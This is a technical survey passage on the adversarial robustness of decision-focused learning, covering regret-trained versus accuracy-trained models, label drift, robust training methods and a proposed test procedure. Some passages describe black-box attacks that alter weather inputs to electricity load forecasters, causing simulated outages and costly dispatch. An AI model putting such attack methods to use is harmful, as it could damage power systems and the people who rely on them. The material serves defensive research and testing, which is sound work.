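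Suppose route 1 takes 2w longer than route 2, where w is a feature. A model that predicts a difference of 1.2w always ranks the routes correctly, so it has zero regret. If w = 2, route 2 is faster by 4. When the police add a delay of 3 to route 2, it is still faster by 1, but the model predicted a gap of only 2.4, so the smuggler switches to route 1. The same mistake occurs whenever w is between 1.5 and 2.5. Training on regret doesn't correct the predicted difference from 1.2w to 2w, because regret is already zero, and SPO+ stops correcting the difference once it exceeds w.

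Farhat's hypothesis predicts this kind of failure, in which wrong predictions lead to good decisions until something changes. The experiments support it in some conditions. On a 5 × 5 grid with a strongly nonlinear relationship between features and costs, SPO+ training gave lower regret than two-stage training when there were no delays, but about 13 percentage points higher regret when up to five roads had delays. When the relationship was closer to linear, the two methods had similar average regret with and without delays, but SPO+ results varied more between runs with delays.

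On a road network from Anaheim, California, with 914 road segments and a small neural network as the predictor, the better method depended on how nonlinear the costs were. At degree 10, SPO+ had lower regret without delays, but two-stage training had clearly lower regret with them. At degree 12, SPO+ had lower regret in both cases, by about 100 percentage points under delays. Hartmann and Naghizadeh think that decision-focused training does better when the costs are too complex for the model to learn. However, each result comes from only five simulations with synthetic costs, and a small increase in degree reversed the order under delays.

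## Whether models trained for accuracy hold up better

Farhat's benchmark cannot settle whether training for accuracy is safer than training on regret, because its two-stage baseline faced only the prediction-focused attack. The most direct comparison of the two kinds of training uses label drift, where the true quantities change between training and use. Johnson-Yu, Wang and colleagues (2023) outlined the idea in *Modeling Robustness in Decision-Focused Learning as a Stackelberg Game* and knew of no earlier work comparing the robustness of the two. Johnson-Yu, Finocchiaro and colleagues give the proofs and experiments in *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Predict-Then-Optimize Frameworks*. Their decision-focused models had higher prediction error on all four tasks but led to clearly better decisions on two.

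### The hospital-bed example

In one task, a hospital decides how many overflow beds to provide. A model predicts demand, and the optimiser picks the number of beds with the highest payoff for that prediction. An adversary then sees the decision and changes the true demand by up to r, in whichever direction lowers the payoff most. The adversary represents bad luck, such as a new viral variant that changes how patients fare.

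If s is the number of beds minus the demand, the payoff is

1/(1 + e^(−2(s + 2.73))) − 1/(0.91 × (1 + 25e^(−(s + 2.73)/6)))

This is 0.93 when beds match demand and 0.90 with three beds too many, but only 0.33 with three too few.

If demand can drift by up to 3 beds, a hospital that provides exactly the original demand gets a payoff of 0.33 in the worst case. With 1.5 spare beds (the formula allows fractions), the largest drifts leave it either 1.5 beds short or 4.5 over, and the payoff is about 0.87 either way. If no drift occurs, the spare beds lower the payoff only from 0.93 to 0.92. But the optimiser provides almost exactly as many beds as the model predicts. The hospital therefore gets the spare beds only if the model overpredicts demand by 1.5, which squared error would penalise.

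A buffer does not help if shortages and surpluses are equally bad. If the payoff is 1 − s², where s is the size of the shortage or surplus, and drift is at most 0.5, an exact prediction guarantees a payoff of at least 0.75. Adding 0.1 to the prediction lowers that guarantee to 0.64, because the adversary can create a surplus of 0.6.

Johnson-Yu and colleagues prove that anticipating drift can help only if the payoff is asymmetric, meaning that some drifts of the full size r harm the best decision more than others. Their proof assumes that the payoff can't fall in both directions as the true value moves. Neither payoff above meets this assumption, but the calculations lead directly to the same conclusion for both.

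### Training against drift

The robust version of decision-focused learning repeats these steps for every training example:

1. Predict the unknown quantities and solve for the best decision.
2. Search for the drift, within the budget r, that most lowers the payoff of that decision.
3. Calculate the payoff under that drift.
4. Adjust the model's weights to raise this payoff, using the gradient through the optimiser.

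The second step searches with an iterated attack on the true quantities, restarted several times, so it adds a lot of computation to every pass through the data. The robust version of two-stage learning runs the same search but then trains the model to predict the drifted quantities as accurately as possible.

If a model can produce any prediction, robust decision-focused training does at least as well in the worst case as robust two-stage training, almost by definition, because it maximises the worst-case payoff. Johnson-Yu and colleagues also argue that it can do strictly better, but their proof assumes that the robust two-stage model predicts the original value exactly. That assumption fails in the hospital example, where predicting one bed too many reduces the worst-case error from 3 to 2, because the worst drift is still three beds upwards. Robust two-stage training therefore also encourages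 the model to learn a buffer, and the evidence for a real difference between the two methods comes from the experiments.

### Results on four tasks

The experiments compared standard and robust versions of both kinds of training and averaged the results over 30 random seeds. The robust models were trained with the same drift budget they later faced. None of the predictive models could fit its data perfectly.

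In the hospital bed problem, both decision-focused versions made better decisions than both two-stage versions, and both learned to overestimate demand. The standard decision-focused version learned this even though it was trained without drift, probably because its own prediction errors had already led to heavy penalties for shortages, and a buffer against those errors also covers some drift. Robust decision-focused training led to better decisions than the standard version only when the drift was large, at budgets of 3, 4 and 5, with p-values from below 0.01 to below 0.00001.

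**Choosing the best item.** A linear model predicts the utility of several items from features with a cubic relationship to utility, and the optimiser picks the item with the highest prediction. Decision-focused learning again did better. The worst drift subtracts r from the utility of whichever item the model picked, so every choice loses the same amount and no prediction can guard against it. The payoff is still asymmetric, so asymmetry is necessary but not sufficient for anticipating drift to help. The decision-focused models must have done better because they picked items that were better before the drift. The robust version gave more consistent results between runs.

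Johnson-Yu and colleagues class the portfolio payoff as symmetric because its penalty for risk is symmetric, and they did not expect robust training to help. It helped anyway, most of all for decision-focused learning, and they attribute this to the imperfect predictive models. A simpler explanation is that a model can defend against drift by predicting returns that are closer together, which can make the optimiser spread the money across stocks. Drift affects only the returns, and the worst drift lowers each stock's return in proportion to how much of it the investor holds. If the drift has size r, an investor with everything in one stock loses r, while one with equal amounts in four stocks loses r/2.

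In the fourth task, choosing websites for advertisements, all four methods had similar results, with decision-focused learning slightly ahead of two-stage learning.

Robust decision-focused models usually beat robust two-stage models, even when the drift was larger or smaller than they had been trained for. They could do worse when they had been trained for drift that did not occur.

### When the truth moves and when the prediction moves

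These results are consistent with the evidence that decision-focused models can be fragile under input attack. Label drift changes the true labels but not the prediction or the decision, whereas an input attack changes the prediction, leaves the true labels alone, and does harm when the new prediction leads to a different decision.

In the two-route example, models A and B both send the lorry along the coast road, which takes four hours. If drift adds two hours to that road, the trip takes six hours under either model. But an attacker has to lower the congestion reading by 1.25 to flip model A's decision and by only 0.25 to flip model B's. A label-drift test would give the two models the same score because that score doesn't depend on the decision margin.

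The two threats are more alike in the hospital example, where the payoff depends only on the difference between beds and demand. Lowering the forecast by 3 creates the same shortage as raising demand by 3, so a buffer helps against both. But label drift is the same size for every model, while the effect of an input attack depends on the model's sensitivity. Suppose an attacker can change one feature by 0.2. If an accurate model's forecast falls by 10 per unit of that feature, the hospital ends up 2 beds short, for a payoff of 0.76. If the model has a buffer of 1.5 but three times the sensitivity, the hospital ends up 4.5 beds short, for a payoff of about zero. Johnson-Yu and colleagues did not measure sensitivity, so their results do not show which kind of model would do better under input attack.

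### High costs without decision-focused training

Electricity operators schedule their generators from a day-ahead forecast of demand. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019) attacked three kinds of neural network trained to forecast Swiss demand with the smallest average error. The attacker could change only the temperature forecasts from an outside weather service, and by no more than 4°F.

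They tried two attacks that need no access to the model's weights. In the first, the attacker develops the attack on a substitute model trained on historical data, then uses it on the real model. In the second, the attacker queries the real model, moving each temperature slightly up and down to estimate how the forecast changes. Both took less than a second per forecast on a laptop. Both push the forecast as far as possible in one direction, without calculating costs or using any knowledge of the power system.

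The attacks raised the average forecast error from between 1.5% and 1.7% to between 9% and 13%. When the attacker pushed the forecasts up, the simulated operator started generators it did not need. With the larger temperature changes, the extra cost on some days was as much as the cost of four or five hours of normal operation, at about $72,000 an hour.

Pushing the forecasts down did more harm. A 4°F change could lower the forecast by more than 1,000 megawatts. Demand normally ran between 6,500 and 9,500 megawatts, and the operator kept only 3% of the forecast in reserve. In a 70-day test, the operator had to cut off some customers on 19 days under the substitute attack and 22 days under the query attack. The running generators could not change their output fast enough to follow demand on 63 days under the substitute attack and 60 days under the query attack. Chen and colleagues give no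 such counts for clean forecasts, so some of these failures, especially the generators' failures to follow demand, might have happened without an attack.

In routing, an error shared by every road may cancel out, but an error in total demand leaves the operator with too much or too little power. An attack on prediction error therefore also works well here as an attack on the decision. However, it is easier to notice, because the forecast error rose six- to eightfold and the operator would see this once the actual demand was known.

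*Adversarial Examples for Model-Based Control* (Li, Topcu and Chinchali, 2022) reports an even larger increase in cost, but without a trained forecaster. The attack alters a series of hourly electricity demand that is given directly to a battery controller. The controller tries to keep the battery half full over 120 hours without charging or discharging too much, and its cost is the sum of the squared deviations from half full and the squared charging amounts. The attack's bound limits the Euclidean length of the 120 changes taken together, and this length also determines the forecast error.

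| Bound on the attack | Typical hourly error | Error as a share of demand | Increase in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.18 | about 1% | 85% |
| 7 | 0.64 | about 4% | 1,000% |
| 20 | 1.83 | about 12% | 8,500% |

The shares in the third column are estimates calculated from the controller's settings and the reported costs. The added cost grows with the square of the error, so an error ten times as large adds a hundred times as much cost.

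The direction of the error matters just as much. For an error e, a list of 120 hourly changes, the added cost is eᵀΨe, where the matrix Ψ depends only on the controller and the battery. The worst direction is the eigenvector of Ψ with the largest eigenvalue, and an attacker can compute it without seeing the demand data. With these settings, an error in that direction adds roughly a hundred times as much cost as random noise of the same length, which has the same MSE. Li and colleagues also found a large difference between the two in their simulations.

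The worst error here either overstates demand in every hour or understates it in every hour, and is largest at the start. These errors add up, so the battery's charge moves further from half full each hour. A nearly constant error is among the most harmful for the battery, whereas a constant error in the predicted road times did no harm when every route had the same number of roads.

The 8,500% figure probably overstates the danger to a real operator. The calculation fixes all 120 charging decisions at the start, so the controller never corrects the growing deviation. A controller that measured the charge and replanned every hour should lose much less. The experiment also fed the altered series straight to the controller, so it did not test how easily an attacker could cause such errors by changing a forecaster's inputs.

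*Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) studies another grid decision, how operators reconnect customers after a blackout. An attacker who alters public weather data can distort the load forecast so that it leads to a plan the network cannot carry out under the actual load. The attacker does not need to know that load in advance and can instead push the forecast away from past load profiles or a substitute forecast. *Mind the Intention* (2026) lists further attacks on load and solar forecasts, including some that directly target generator operating costs. Kortmann and Cramer's attacks on German price forecasts changed the solar and onshore wind inputs most.

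### Worst-case traffic for learned routing

Computer networks provide a test of systems trained directly on the final objective. In *DOTE*, Perry, Frujeri and colleagues trained a neural network to divide traffic among the paths of a large network, using only records of past demand. DOTE doesn't predict future demand or run a solver when in use, so it goes further than decision-focused learning, which does both.

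DOTE does well on ordinary traffic. *FIGRET* (2024) found that DOTE's congestion on GEANT, a European research network, was usually close to that of a system with perfect knowledge of demand, but with occasional peaks. *Stable and Fault-Tolerant Decentralized Traffic Engineering* (2025) compared DOTE with Symphony, a rival system that doesn't use past demand. DOTE matched Symphony's congestion on randomly chosen demands but did worse on the demands furthest from DOTE's training average.

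Neither study searched for the worst possible traffic. Namyar, Schapira and colleagues did, in *End-to-End Performance Analysis of Learning-enabled Systems*, and found that a state-of-the-art learned routing system could perform six times worse than the optimum, a much larger gap than its developers had found.

*Blackbox Performance Analysis of LLM-based Network Control* (Alizadeh, Namyar and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer systems. LMTE uses a language model, and Teal uses a graph neural network trained by reinforcement learning. Both scored above 99.5% on test data. The search tool, LENS, needs no access to either system's internals. It edits the traffic demands step by step and learns which edits widen the gap between the system's routing and the best possible routing. It then freezes the demands that contribute most to the gap and continues editing the rest.

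LENS found traffic for which the gap between what LMTE carried and the optimum was 57.5% of the network's total capacity. For Teal, the gap was 64.7%. When neither individual demands nor total demand could exceed their highest levels in the training data, the gaps were 15.4% for LMTE and 9.4% for Teal. In a separate task, assigning processors to computing jobs, the largest gap on the test set was 4 units of throughput, but LENS found gaps above 100 with inputs close to the training data.

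High average scores do not rule out very bad results on particular inputs. But the altered traffic in these tests is real demand that the network has to carry, not a false report of demand, so a solver given the same input would have routed it optimally. The gaps for LMTE and Teal therefore come from replacing the solver with a neural network, which decision-focused learning does not do. LENS also found bad inputs for a hand-written rule that sends small demands along their shortest path and optimises only the large ones.

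### What is peculiar to decision-focused learning

Models trained for accuracy can also be vulnerable to altered inputs. The Swiss forecasting models were accurate on clean data but still responded strongly to small temperature changes, because fitting the data well does not limit a model's sensitivity to input combinations absent from the data.

Training on regret can leave the predicted gap between decisions far too small, as in model B, while training on squared error pushes that gap towards the true one. The advantage of squared error depends on the model being accurate. On problems too complex for the model to fit, two-stage learning can also predict gaps that are too small, and may choose the wrong decision before any attack.

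Decision-focused training can also produce useful errors, which make prediction error a weaker warning sign. For example, the hospital model predicts 1.5 beds too many. An attack that lowers its forecast by 3 beds makes it 1.5 beds too low, so the squared error stays at 2.25. The same attack on an exact forecast raises the squared error from 0 to 9. An operator who watched only the error would notice the second attack and miss the first, although in this case the buffer of 1.5 extra beds also keeps the harm small.

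A forecaster trained on costs might learn a similar buffer against power shortages, which did the most damage in the Swiss test, but that would not necessarily be enough. The small-grid forecaster that Xu and colleagues trained on operating cost also faced a heavy penalty for shortages and was still very fragile.

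## Training and testing for decisions that survive an attack

Some robust training methods for decision-focused learning protect against altered features, while others protect against errors in the recorded costs, changed conditions after training, or an opponent who changes the costs. Only altering the features is an input attack. Caunhye and colleagues designed a method for altered features, but tested it on random errors instead of attacks computed to raise regret. The other methods may still help against input attacks if they correct predicted gaps that are too small.

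### Altered inputs

The most direct defence is to choose model weights that minimise regret under the worst feature change within the budget. Caunhye and colleagues consider this for a linear model, m(z) = Mz, but the problem is not convex and they cannot solve it directly. An iterated attack inside the training loop, like the one Johnson-Yu and colleagues run on the true quantities, could approximate it. Caunhye and colleagues instead use smart predict-then-robustly-optimise (SPrO), which makes the optimiser more conservative and trains the model to work with it.

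SPrO replaces changes in the features with changes in the predicted costs. A feature change δ shifts the predictions by Mδ, but SPrO allows any shift whose length is at most λ. This is a good approximation only if M roughly preserves lengths. In the SPrO experiment, five features determine the costs of 30 roads, so feature changes can move the predictions in only five independent directions, while SPrO allows shifts in all 30. λ also stays fixed during training, so if the model becomes more sensitive, the same feature change can cause a shift larger than λ.

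The optimiser then plans for the worst shift. For a decision w, that shift points along w and adds λ‖w‖ to the cost, so the robust optimiser minimises

ĉ·w + λ‖w‖

Suppose a company can divide a fleet of lorries between the coast road, which takes 4 hours, and the motorway, which takes 5. Lowering the congestion reading by 0.5 shifts the predictions by a distance of 0.51, so λ = 0.51 covers this attack. Model A predicts a gap of 1 hour, which the attack shrinks to 0.6. Both gaps exceed λ, so the robust optimiser keeps the whole fleet on the coast road. Model B predicts a gap of only 0.2 hours, and the robust optimiser sends 64% of the fleet along the coast on the clean input and 36% under attack. Compared with the ordinary optimiser, this lowers Model B's average regret under attack from 1 hour per lorry to 0.64, but raises it from 0 to 0.36 when there is no attack.

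The defence has no effect with a single lorry, because each route is a decision vector of length 1 and the penalty adds λ to both. In a knapsack problem with indivisible items, the penalty depends only on how many items the optimiser picks. SPrO therefore suits problems with divisible decisions, such as flows through a network.

For training, let w_R(ĉ) be the robust decision for the predicted costs and w_R(c) the one for the true costs. The SPrO loss is how much more w_R(ĉ) costs than w_R(c) at the true costs, or zero if it costs less. This loss is not convex, so Caunhye and colleagues train on an upper bound, SPrO+, whose convex form is

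max over feasible w of [(c − ĉ)·w − λ‖w‖] + ĉ·w_R(c) + λ‖w_R(c)‖ − c·w_R(c)

With λ = 0, the formula above is SPO+ without the factor of 2. The paper's definition takes the maximum only over decisions that are robustly optimal for the prediction, which makes it non-convex. In the earlier example with roads of 20 and 25 minutes, it jumps from 0 to 5 where the two predictions cross. The convex program in the paper's proof takes the maximum over all feasible decisions, as the formula does.

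They also derive conditions for SPrO+ to have a lower loss than SPO+. One condition needs a λ at least as large as the length of the prediction error, but no larger than

(c·x*(c) − Ĉ‖w_R(c)‖) / (‖x*(c)‖ + ‖w_R(c)‖)

where Ĉ is an upper limit on the length of the predicted cost vector. No positive λ can meet both requirements. The true cost vector has a length of at most Ĉ + λ, so the lowest true cost is at most (Ĉ + λ)‖w_R(c)‖, which makes the fraction smaller than λ. Another comparison, of average losses, treats the true costs as random and unrelated to the predictions. Caunhye and colleagues also point out that a lower loss does not guarantee cheaper decisions, because SPrO and SPO measure loss against different baselines. With a very large λ, for example, the robust optimiser makes the same decision whatever the prediction, so the SPrO loss is zero however poor that decision is.

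The evidence for SPrO therefore comes mainly from an experiment. Caunhye and colleagues sent 10 units of flow through a random network with 10 nodes and 30 roads. They trained on 100 clean examples, then measured regret on 100 altered versions of the data. Average regret was 10.3 for SPrO+ and 32.5 for SPO+, with standard deviations of 2.9 and 6.7. Doubling λ narrowed the gap, but SPrO+ still had lower regret in all 100 versions. On a network twice as large, average regret was 7.8 for SPrO+ and 28.6 for SPO+.

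Another defence protected the predictions instead of the decision, by raising each road's predicted cost to its worst case separately. On the smaller network with the original λ, regret was mostly between 38 and 85, worse than with SPO+. The ordinary optimiser could still jump from one route to another, and raising each road's cost separately ignored which roads compete.

Two aspects of the experiment weaken the result. As described, each road's cost varies around a value set by the average features, so an example's own features say nothing about its costs. A model that ignored the features would be just as accurate, and altering its inputs would have no effect. The description also applies the limit λ to the whole altered prediction rather than to the change in it, so the size of the disturbances is unclear. The comparison omits regret on clean test data and running time.

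Random errors are also a weak substitute for an attack. If every feature affects the predicted gap equally, an attacker can push every change in the same direction, while random changes partly cancel. With n features, the attack moves the gap about √n times as far as random changes of the same size. That is about 2 times as far for the five features here and about 20 times as far for the 384 input numbers in the electricity problem.

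The convex upper bound also works with neural networks because it depends only on their predictions. Caunhye and colleagues acknowledge that the link between feature changes and a fixed λ does not hold for these networks, and their comparisons with SPO+ assume a linear model.

Tan and colleagues use a similar robust optimiser, with the penalty (γ/2)‖w‖². On transport and portfolio problems, training with this optimiser from the start gave lower or similar decision loss compared with adding it to a model already trained with an ordinary one. The improvement was clearest with little data, many decision variables or a badly misspecified model. Their statistical guarantees extend beyond linear models but cover average performance on data like the training set, not performance under attack.

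A model can undo this kind of protection by making its predictions larger. Tan and colleagues show that the robust decision depends only on ĉ/γ, so a linear model with no limit on its weights can produce the same decisions at any γ above zero. The same is true of SPrO's optimiser and λ. If model B predicted (60, 62), the whole fleet would take the coast road on the clean input and the motorway under attack, as if there were no defence. Training on a surrogate loss that ties the predictions to the size of the true costs discourages such scaling. Tan and colleagues start with such a surrogate, but then refine the model's predictions using the decision loss, which does not constrain their scale.

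### Errors in recorded costs and changed conditions

*Robust Losses for Decision-Focused Learning* (Schutte, Postek and Yorke-Smith, 2024) deals with noise in the training data. Its example is a coffee stand that turns each day's chocolate into ice cream, cookies or hot chocolate, depending on the temperature. If cookies are never the most profitable choice on the recorded days, a model trained on regret only has to predict less profit for cookies than for the best option. It learns little about what cookies are worth, so it may miss a mild day when they would sell best.

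Their three losses compare the model's decision with a wider set of good decisions. The first uses a decision that holds up if the recorded costs are somewhat wrong, the second uses the best few decisions instead of only the best one, and the third uses the costs on days with similar features. On three problems, average test regret fell with no increase in computing time per pass through the data. However, the losses are designed to handle noise rather than attacks on the inputs.

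Yamao, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Decision-Focused Learning via Worst-Case Regret Minimization*, train against the worst error in the recorded costs. For every cost vector c′ in a set around the recorded costs, they calculate the regret of the model's decision and take the largest value:

max over c′ of [c′·x*(ĉ) − c′·x*(c′)]

Suppose the recorded times are 4 hours by the coast road and 5 by the motorway, and each could be wrong by up to 0.8 hours. The coast road's worst-case regret is 0.6 hours, when it really takes 4.8 hours and the motorway takes 4.2. The motorway's worst-case regret is 2.6 hours, when it really takes 5.8 hours and the coast road takes 3.2.

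Their second loss accounts for changed conditions by covering every distribution of costs within a given Wasserstein distance of the one in the data. The Wasserstein distance is the least average movement needed to turn one distribution into another. Training finds the worst of these distributions, holds it fixed and calculates the slope of the loss there. Yamao and colleagues report lower regret and more stable solutions than with existing robust methods.

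Both losses change the costs used to judge a decision but leave the features unchanged. Like the label-drift test described earlier, they give models A and B the same score, although B is much easier to attack.

*3D-Learning* (2026) also trains for changed conditions, using a diffusion model (a generator trained to turn noise into realistic data) to produce difficult cases. Training on decisions gave 6.1% better decisions on average than the same procedure with squared error, though it did slightly worse on some datasets. Preparing for too wide a range of conditions led to worse decisions on real data, because the model gave weight to conditions that never arose.

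*Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) replaces average regret with conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average regret over the worst share of cases. Suppose one model loses 0.3 hours on each of ten days, while another loses 3 hours on one day and nothing on the rest. Both have an average regret of 0.3 hours, but over the worst 10% of days, the first model's regret is 0.3 hours and the second's is 3. An attacker who can choose the day would rather target the second model. CVaR training can discourage large losses that appear in the training data, but it doesn't search for input changes that would cause new ones.

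### An opponent who changes the costs

Hartmann and Naghizadeh train the smuggler's model to account for delays that the police may add. For each training example, they add the same delays to the predicted and true costs, solve for the best route under each, and measure regret with the delays included. They average the regret over three sets of delays.

The method catches errors that ordinary regret misses. Model B has zero regret when it predicts (6.0, 6.2) and the true times are (4, 5). Adding half an hour to the coast road gives true times of 4.5 and 5, so the coast is still faster. But the predictions become 6.5 and 6.2, so the model switches to the motorway and loses half an hour. Training on this loss pushes the model to widen the gap between its predictions. Rescaling the predictions does not hide the problem either. If model B predicted (60, 62), a delay of 1.5 hours on the coast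 road would make the motorway faster, but the predictions would be 61.5 and 62, so the model would stay on the coast road.

For their two-route example, Hartmann and Naghizadeh prove, for linear predictors only, that training with delays requires the model to predict the difference between the routes correctly, not only their order. Predicting this difference correctly should also make input attacks harder, but they did not test altered features, and the method does not limit the model's sensitivity to unusual features.

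They choose the delays either at random or by finding the worst ones for the true costs. Training with random delays takes about three times as many solver runs as ordinary training, because each example has three scenarios. Finding the worst delays also means solving an NP-hard problem for each scenario, which can take very long on large networks. These problems depend only on the true costs, so they need solving only once, before training starts.

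The benefits depended on the problem. On the 5 × 5 grid with strongly nonlinear costs, ordinary SPO+ training led to about 13 percentage points more regret under delays than two-stage learning. Training on random delays lowered regret to about 3 points below two-stage learning, and training on the worst delays lowered it to about 6 points below. Without delays, training on random delays did about as well as ordinary SPO+, while training on the worst delays led to about 2 points more regret, an increase of roughly a fifth.

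On the Anaheim network with the less nonlinear costs, however, two-stage learning still did better under delays than all the decision-focused methods, including the new random and worst-case versions. Even without delays, the worst-case version had about 7 points more regret than ordinary SPO+. With the more nonlinear costs, ordinary SPO+ beat two-stage learning under delays by about 100 points, the random version by about 110, and the worst-case version by about 150. Hartmann and Naghizadeh conclude that their method restores the advantage of decision-focused learning without making ordinary decisions worse, but the Anaheim results with less nonlinear costs contradict both parts of that conclusion.

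### Adding prediction error to the training loss

A simpler defence is to train on regret plus a multiple of the squared prediction error. The one-way bound favours this because it also applies under attack. The prediction error after an attack is at most the clean error plus the shift that the attack causes, so

regret under attack ≤ D × (clean prediction error + shift in the predictions)

where D is the largest distance between two feasible decisions. This holds for neural networks as well as linear models, provided there is a limit on the shift. Low clean regret gives no comparable guarantee. At d = 0.5, the bound rules out a one-hour loss for model A but not for model B.

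The bound shows that low error and low sensitivity together are enough for a decision to survive an attack, but minimising squared error is an imprecise way to achieve this. Squared error ranks model D well above model C, although D's decision is much easier to flip. Penalising errors in the predicted gap would rank these models better, because the gap is exact in A and C but 0.8 hours too small in B and D. Minimising squared error can also remove useful errors, such as the hospital's buffer of 1.5 beds. It also doesn't limit how strongly the model responds to unusual inputs, which would need a separate penalty on the weights or slopes.

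The evidence for mixed losses comes from ordinary test data. *Decision-Driven Regularization* finds that training for decisions without controlling prediction accuracy can lead to overfitting and worse decisions. *Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning* (Jeon, Bae and colleagues, 2025) combines the gradients of the prediction and decision losses to stabilize training. The method gave lower and more stable test regret without extra training time, but it needs exact gradients of the decision loss, so it does not directly suit discrete problems.

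Other results conflict with this. The robust method of Tan and colleagues often made better decisions despite larger prediction errors. In Farhat's benchmark, the method that fits the gaps between decisions was never among those with the most stable decisions, although the attacks were not equally strong. The Anaheim results suggest that a prediction-error term helps most when the model can fit the costs reasonably well. Otherwise, the term may bring the model's decisions closer to the poor ones made by two-stage learning.

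### Using margins to find sensitive cases

Margins can show which cases need attention and which training examples make them fragile. Zhang and colleagues developed reduced-cost influence functions for training sets in which some recorded costs are wrong. Their method needs a small set of cases with trusted costs. For each one, it uses reduced costs to find the closest switch to another decision, then estimates how giving a training example more weight would move the prediction towards or away from that switch.

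For a linear model fitted by least squares, the influence is minus the product of two numbers. One is the training example's prediction error (predicted minus recorded cost) in the direction of the switch, and the other measures how similar its features are to those of the trusted case. Suppose the motorway's recorded time is far too low on a day with features similar to today's. Giving that day more weight lowers today's predicted motorway time and narrows the coast road's lead.

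The method gives more weight to examples that strengthen correct decisions or weaken wrong ones, then refits the model. On a 4 × 4 grid, Zhang and colleagues added random noise to the costs in 20% of 400 training examples and kept 100 trusted ones. Five rounds of reweighting lowered regret from 1.003 to 0.944. A model trained on entirely clean data reached 0.851, so reweighting removed 39% of the regret added by the noise. The improvement came from measuring how each example affected the margins of other cases, since weighting examples only by their own margins left regret at 1.004.

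With a neural network and a slightly different grid, five rounds of reweighting raised regret from 1.432 to 1.451, but a single, simpler reweighting lowered it to 1.396. Zhang and colleagues think errors in the influence estimates build up over the rounds. They tested random errors in the training costs, not deliberate poisoning or altered inputs. A tester looking for cases vulnerable to an input attack would also have to divide each predicted gap by its sensitivity to the features.

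A large margin Γ, the predicted gap between the chosen decision and the next best, does not show that an input is genuine. *Beyond Prediction Residuals* (2026) uses past cases to set a threshold η so that a new case's SPO+ loss should stay below η with a chosen probability. If another decision is truly better than the chosen one by g, the SPO+ loss is at least g + 2Γ. So if the loss stays below η, regret is at most η − 2Γ, and it is zero if η ≤ 2Γ.

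With η = 1 hour, the check certifies model A's choice of the coast road, because the gap between the two predicted times is also 1 hour. But if an attacker lowers the congestion reading by 2.5, the model predicts (3.5, 2.5) and chooses the motorway, again with a 1-hour gap. The check certifies this decision too, although the motorway actually takes an hour longer. Its guarantee depends on new cases resembling past ones, which an attacker can prevent.

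### A test procedure

The following procedure would test defended and ordinary models in the same way. It needs past cases with known true costs.

1. **Set comparable budgets.** Express the change to each feature as a share of its standard deviation, and try several budgets. Include random changes of the same size to show how much of the harm comes from choosing the direction.

2. **Use the same attacks on every model.** Two-stage models should face decision-focused attacks too. The set should include iterated attacks through SPO+ and other surrogates, with random starting points, and attacks that shrink the predicted gap to a chosen harmful decision. For each test case, keep the highest regret that any attack causes.

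3. **Attack the whole system in use.** If the defence includes a robust optimiser, the attack must include it as well. A smoother optimiser gives the attacker a usable gradient, while an ordinary one often has none. A comparison based only on gradients could therefore make the undefended model look safer.

4. **Report clean and attacked regret together.** Give the signed change, the share of decisions that changed and the average over the worst cases. A defence that makes the same poor decision for every input would otherwise look robust. Running time belongs in the comparison too.

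5. **Report robustness radii.** For a linear model, calculate the smallest ratio of predicted gap to sensitivity. For a neural network, the smallest successful attack found gives an upper limit on the radius. Show how much each changed decision would cost.

6. **Compare the attacks with an exact search on small problems.** If exact search finds much more regret than the attacks, the attacks are too weak to support a claim of robustness on larger problems.

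The exact search is practical for a linear model when the optimiser has few possible decisions. For each decision v, the tester asks whether any feature change δ within the budget would make the optimiser choose it:

(m(z) + Mδ)·v ≤ (m(z) + Mδ)·w for every other decision w, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε

These conditions are linear in δ, so a linear program can settle the question. The worst possible regret is the highest true regret among the decisions the attacker can reach, counting the worst one if several tie. The 5 × 5 grid that Hartmann and Naghizadeh used has 70 routes and five features, so each test case needs 70 linear programs with five unknowns. Their 250 test cases would need 17,500.

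Some neural networks allow an exact search by integer programming, as Xu and colleagues showed for their small power grid. This may be too slow for larger networks. The tester can then run the exact search on a smaller version of the problem, but attacks that work well there may not work as well at full size.
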